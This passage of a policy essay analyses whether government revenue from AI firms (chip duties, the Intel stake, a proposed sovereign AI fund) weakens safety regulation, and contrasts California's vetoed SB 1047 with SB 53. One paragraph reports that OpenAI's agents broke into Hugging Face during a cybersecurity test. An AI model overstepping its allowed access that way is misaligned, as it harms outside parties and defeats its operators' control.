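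If Nvidia sold $10 billion of these chips to China in a year, the treasury would receive $2.5 billion, or about 0.05% of federal revenue. The federal budget would not depend on that income. But the duty pays the government for permitting sales that it used to forbid on security grounds, which weakens the case for an export control. It has no effect on whether Congress makes developers test their models.

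The Intel stake is larger. In August 2025 the government received 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Congress had already set aside for Intel's factories. By May 2026 the shares were worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and Trump regretted not asking for more (Shontell (2026), *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump*). By October he put the gain at about $60 billion, enough to cover roughly three days of federal spending. The government holds ordinary shares but has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

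Reuters reports that Trump thinks the government could sell its Intel shares slowly without making the price plummet. An owner that has to sell slowly has a reason to avoid bad news for the company while it sells, and a limit on data centres would be bad news for most chipmakers.

No comparable deal with a model developer exists yet. In June 2026 Trump said that a public stake would make Americans rich and that they would like AI better if they benefited from it (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American public funds (summarised in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).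 In late September Trump ruled out nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic but said he "might" take shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake. Under his bill S. 4825, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, some AI companies would have to hand over half their shares, once, to a public fund with a seven-member commission in charge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the shares would come with votes and board seats, and that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law's constitutionality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the transfer as a tax paid in stock. The bill has not passed, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

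| Source of income | Legal form | State in late 2026 | Votes for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H200 sales to China | 25% import duty on chips passing through the United States | in force, with little known revenue | none |
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, in exchange for grants | worth over $50 billion in May | yes, but mostly pledged to the board |
| OpenAI and other developers | no agreement | Trump "might" take stakes | undecided |
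| S. 4825 | compulsory transfer of 50% of the shares | bill not passed | yes, with board seats |

### Would a public stake weaken restraint?

When a government limits a company in a way that reduces its profits, it loses tax revenue even if it owns no shares. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the government receives 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake also gives it a claim on 5% of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of about 25 cents, and a 50% stake raises the total to 60.5 cents. A small stake would therefore add little to the government's existing dependence, while the 50% stake held by Sanders's fund would almost triple it.

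This comparison probably understates the political effect of a small stake. Developers that spend more than they earn pay little corporate tax, but their share price is updated every day or after every funding round. A president who boasts when the price rises, as Trump does with Intel, would have to explain a fall caused by his own safety rule.

S. 4825 would also pay the public directly from the fund, which could lead voters to defend the industry. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Governor Bill Walker's decision to cut the payment in 2016 to help close a budget deficit badly damaged his popularity, and his successor won the next election promising larger payments. A limit on AI that reduced everyone's cheque could provoke a similar reaction.

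However, votes would give the state powers that it lacks under existing law. A commission with half of the votes and several board seats could see how a company trains and uses its models internally, and could delay a dangerous training run without waiting for Congress. It would also own half of every covered company. In Gan's model, the wish to beat competitors explained roughly half of the extra risk from racing. An owner of all the American labs would gain nothing when one of them beat another, though it would still want them to beat Chinese labs.

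Whether the commission would use its votes for safety depends on who appoints it and what they want. The federal government's "golden share" in US Steel gives it veto rights but no income. In 2025 it reportedly used the share to stop the company from winding down work at an Illinois plant, which protected jobs and production. American regulators have also been more lenient with publicly owned power plants than with private ones, so public ownership alone doesn't guarantee strict regulation.

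A stake like the one in Intel, which brings the government money but hardly any control, is the arrangement most likely to weaken restraint. The government can stop a model without owning shares in the company, as it showed with Anthropic in June 2026. If Congress wanted some of the income from AI without a reason to protect share prices, it could tax the companies and spend part of the money on oversight, as Faivre and Cen suggest. They point out that a tax bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, which most regulation can't. Limiting AI would still reduce tax revenue, but the tax would give inspectors a budget.

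### California's veto and its later law

California depends on technology companies for a noticeable part of its income tax and is home to most of the leading American AI developers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to prevent "critical harms" such as attacks with mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He signed a weaker bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

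| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of training cost | over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with more than $500 million of revenue |
| Main duties | safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut the model down | published safety plan, reports on new models and serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers |
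| Limit on release | none allowed if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | none |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation for a first harmful violation | $1 million per violation |

Newsom gave mainly technical reasons for his veto. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm. But he began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Two weeks earlier, he had said at a technology conference that he wanted the state to stay dominant in AI.

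The objection to selecting models by the computation used to train them can't have been decisive, because SB 53 does the same. The burden on developers changed much more. For a model that took $1 billion of computation to train, the highest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53, which also gave the state no say over the model's release.

California depended on the industry about equally on both dates, since stock pay at technology companies made up a similar share of income tax withholding. The comparison therefore can't show whether dependence matters, though it fits the prediction that a dependent state accepts duties that are cheap to comply with and refuses expensive ones. Other conditions had also changed by the second date. An expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency, Anthropic had endorsed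 SB 53, and Congress had just failed to ban such laws. New York, whose budget relies more on Wall Street, adopted a similar law at the end of 2025, after its governor negotiated it down to something closer to California's. So a state may settle for mild rules without being especially dependent on AI.

California went further on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case is at an early stage, but a win for California could matter more than SB 53, because a court can award damages and order a company to change how it works.

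### Why a dependent state still regulates

The simplest reason is that California's rules have cost developers little. Large developers had already published safety plans before SB 53 required them, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the whole law. The suit could cost OpenAI much more, but if its customers move to Anthropic or Google, most of the jobs and taxes stay in the state.

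California's rules also affect a large part of the risk, because most of the frontier developers in the United States have their headquarters there. California can therefore regulate the companies directly, while Taiwan could only impose rules on its customers' products. This means a higher value of $a$ in the earlier model, which makes restraint more worthwhile for any given cost.

Moving out of California would not help a company much. Whether SB 53 applies depends on the size of the model and of the developer, so a company that moved its head office to Texas but kept doing business in California would probably still have to comply. It would also have to persuade its researchers to move. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 but kept a large factory and many engineers in California.

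State officials still worry that AI companies will leave. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to oppose the plan. He obtained safety commitments and a promise that the company would stay in the state. Bonta evidently considered keeping OpenAI a public benefit worth bargaining for. But he could ask for both at once, which a government in a weaker position could not have done.

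California also divides responsibility between officials. The governor, who vetoed SB 1047, has to propose a balanced budget. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately, can sue a company without having to replace the taxes it pays. At Groningen, by contrast, the Dutch cabinet decided on both revenue and safety. Court rulings did more than safety advice to reduce production there before the cabinet decided in 2018 to close the field.

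### Voters and growth

A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project casts doubt on Sacks's prediction that voters will choose growth over caution. Eighty percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But the survey question mentioned only slower AI development, not lost jobs or smaller pensions, and people might answer differently if their own savings were at risk.

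In its interview with Trump, TIME cited polling in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. Trump replied that data centres lower local taxes, citing Loudoun County, Virginia, which he said received $1.5 billion from them. Yet Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Its legislators were willing to impose a cost on an industry they depended on, at least when doing so raised revenue.

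Voters' dislike of an industry can offset its economic weight. In the earlier model, lobbying makes the industry's extra political weight $m$ positive, but $m$ can be negative if voters enjoy seeing the industry lose money. If AI made up 20% of a state's economy, the state acting alone would choose restraint once $m$ fell below −0.4, meaning that it counted each dollar the industry lost as less than 60 cents.

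Public opinion seems to have protected existing rules better than it has produced strict new ones. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote and the failure of later attempts to override state laws are consistent with the polls. Fortune (2025) also found that voters were voicing doubts just as Trump prepared to promote AI in an election year. But Congress struggles to pass any major bill, so the state laws might have survived even if voters had been indifferent. Congress has not passed a national safety law either, despite the 80% who say they want rules.

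SB 1047 shows that favourable polls can do little to help a bill's supporters. Surveys for groups that backed the bill found large majorities in favour, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce that described it less favourably found more people against it than for it. Probably few respondents knew the bill well or would have changed their vote over it, so Newsom could veto it at little political risk, whereas the companies that opposed it were following it closely.
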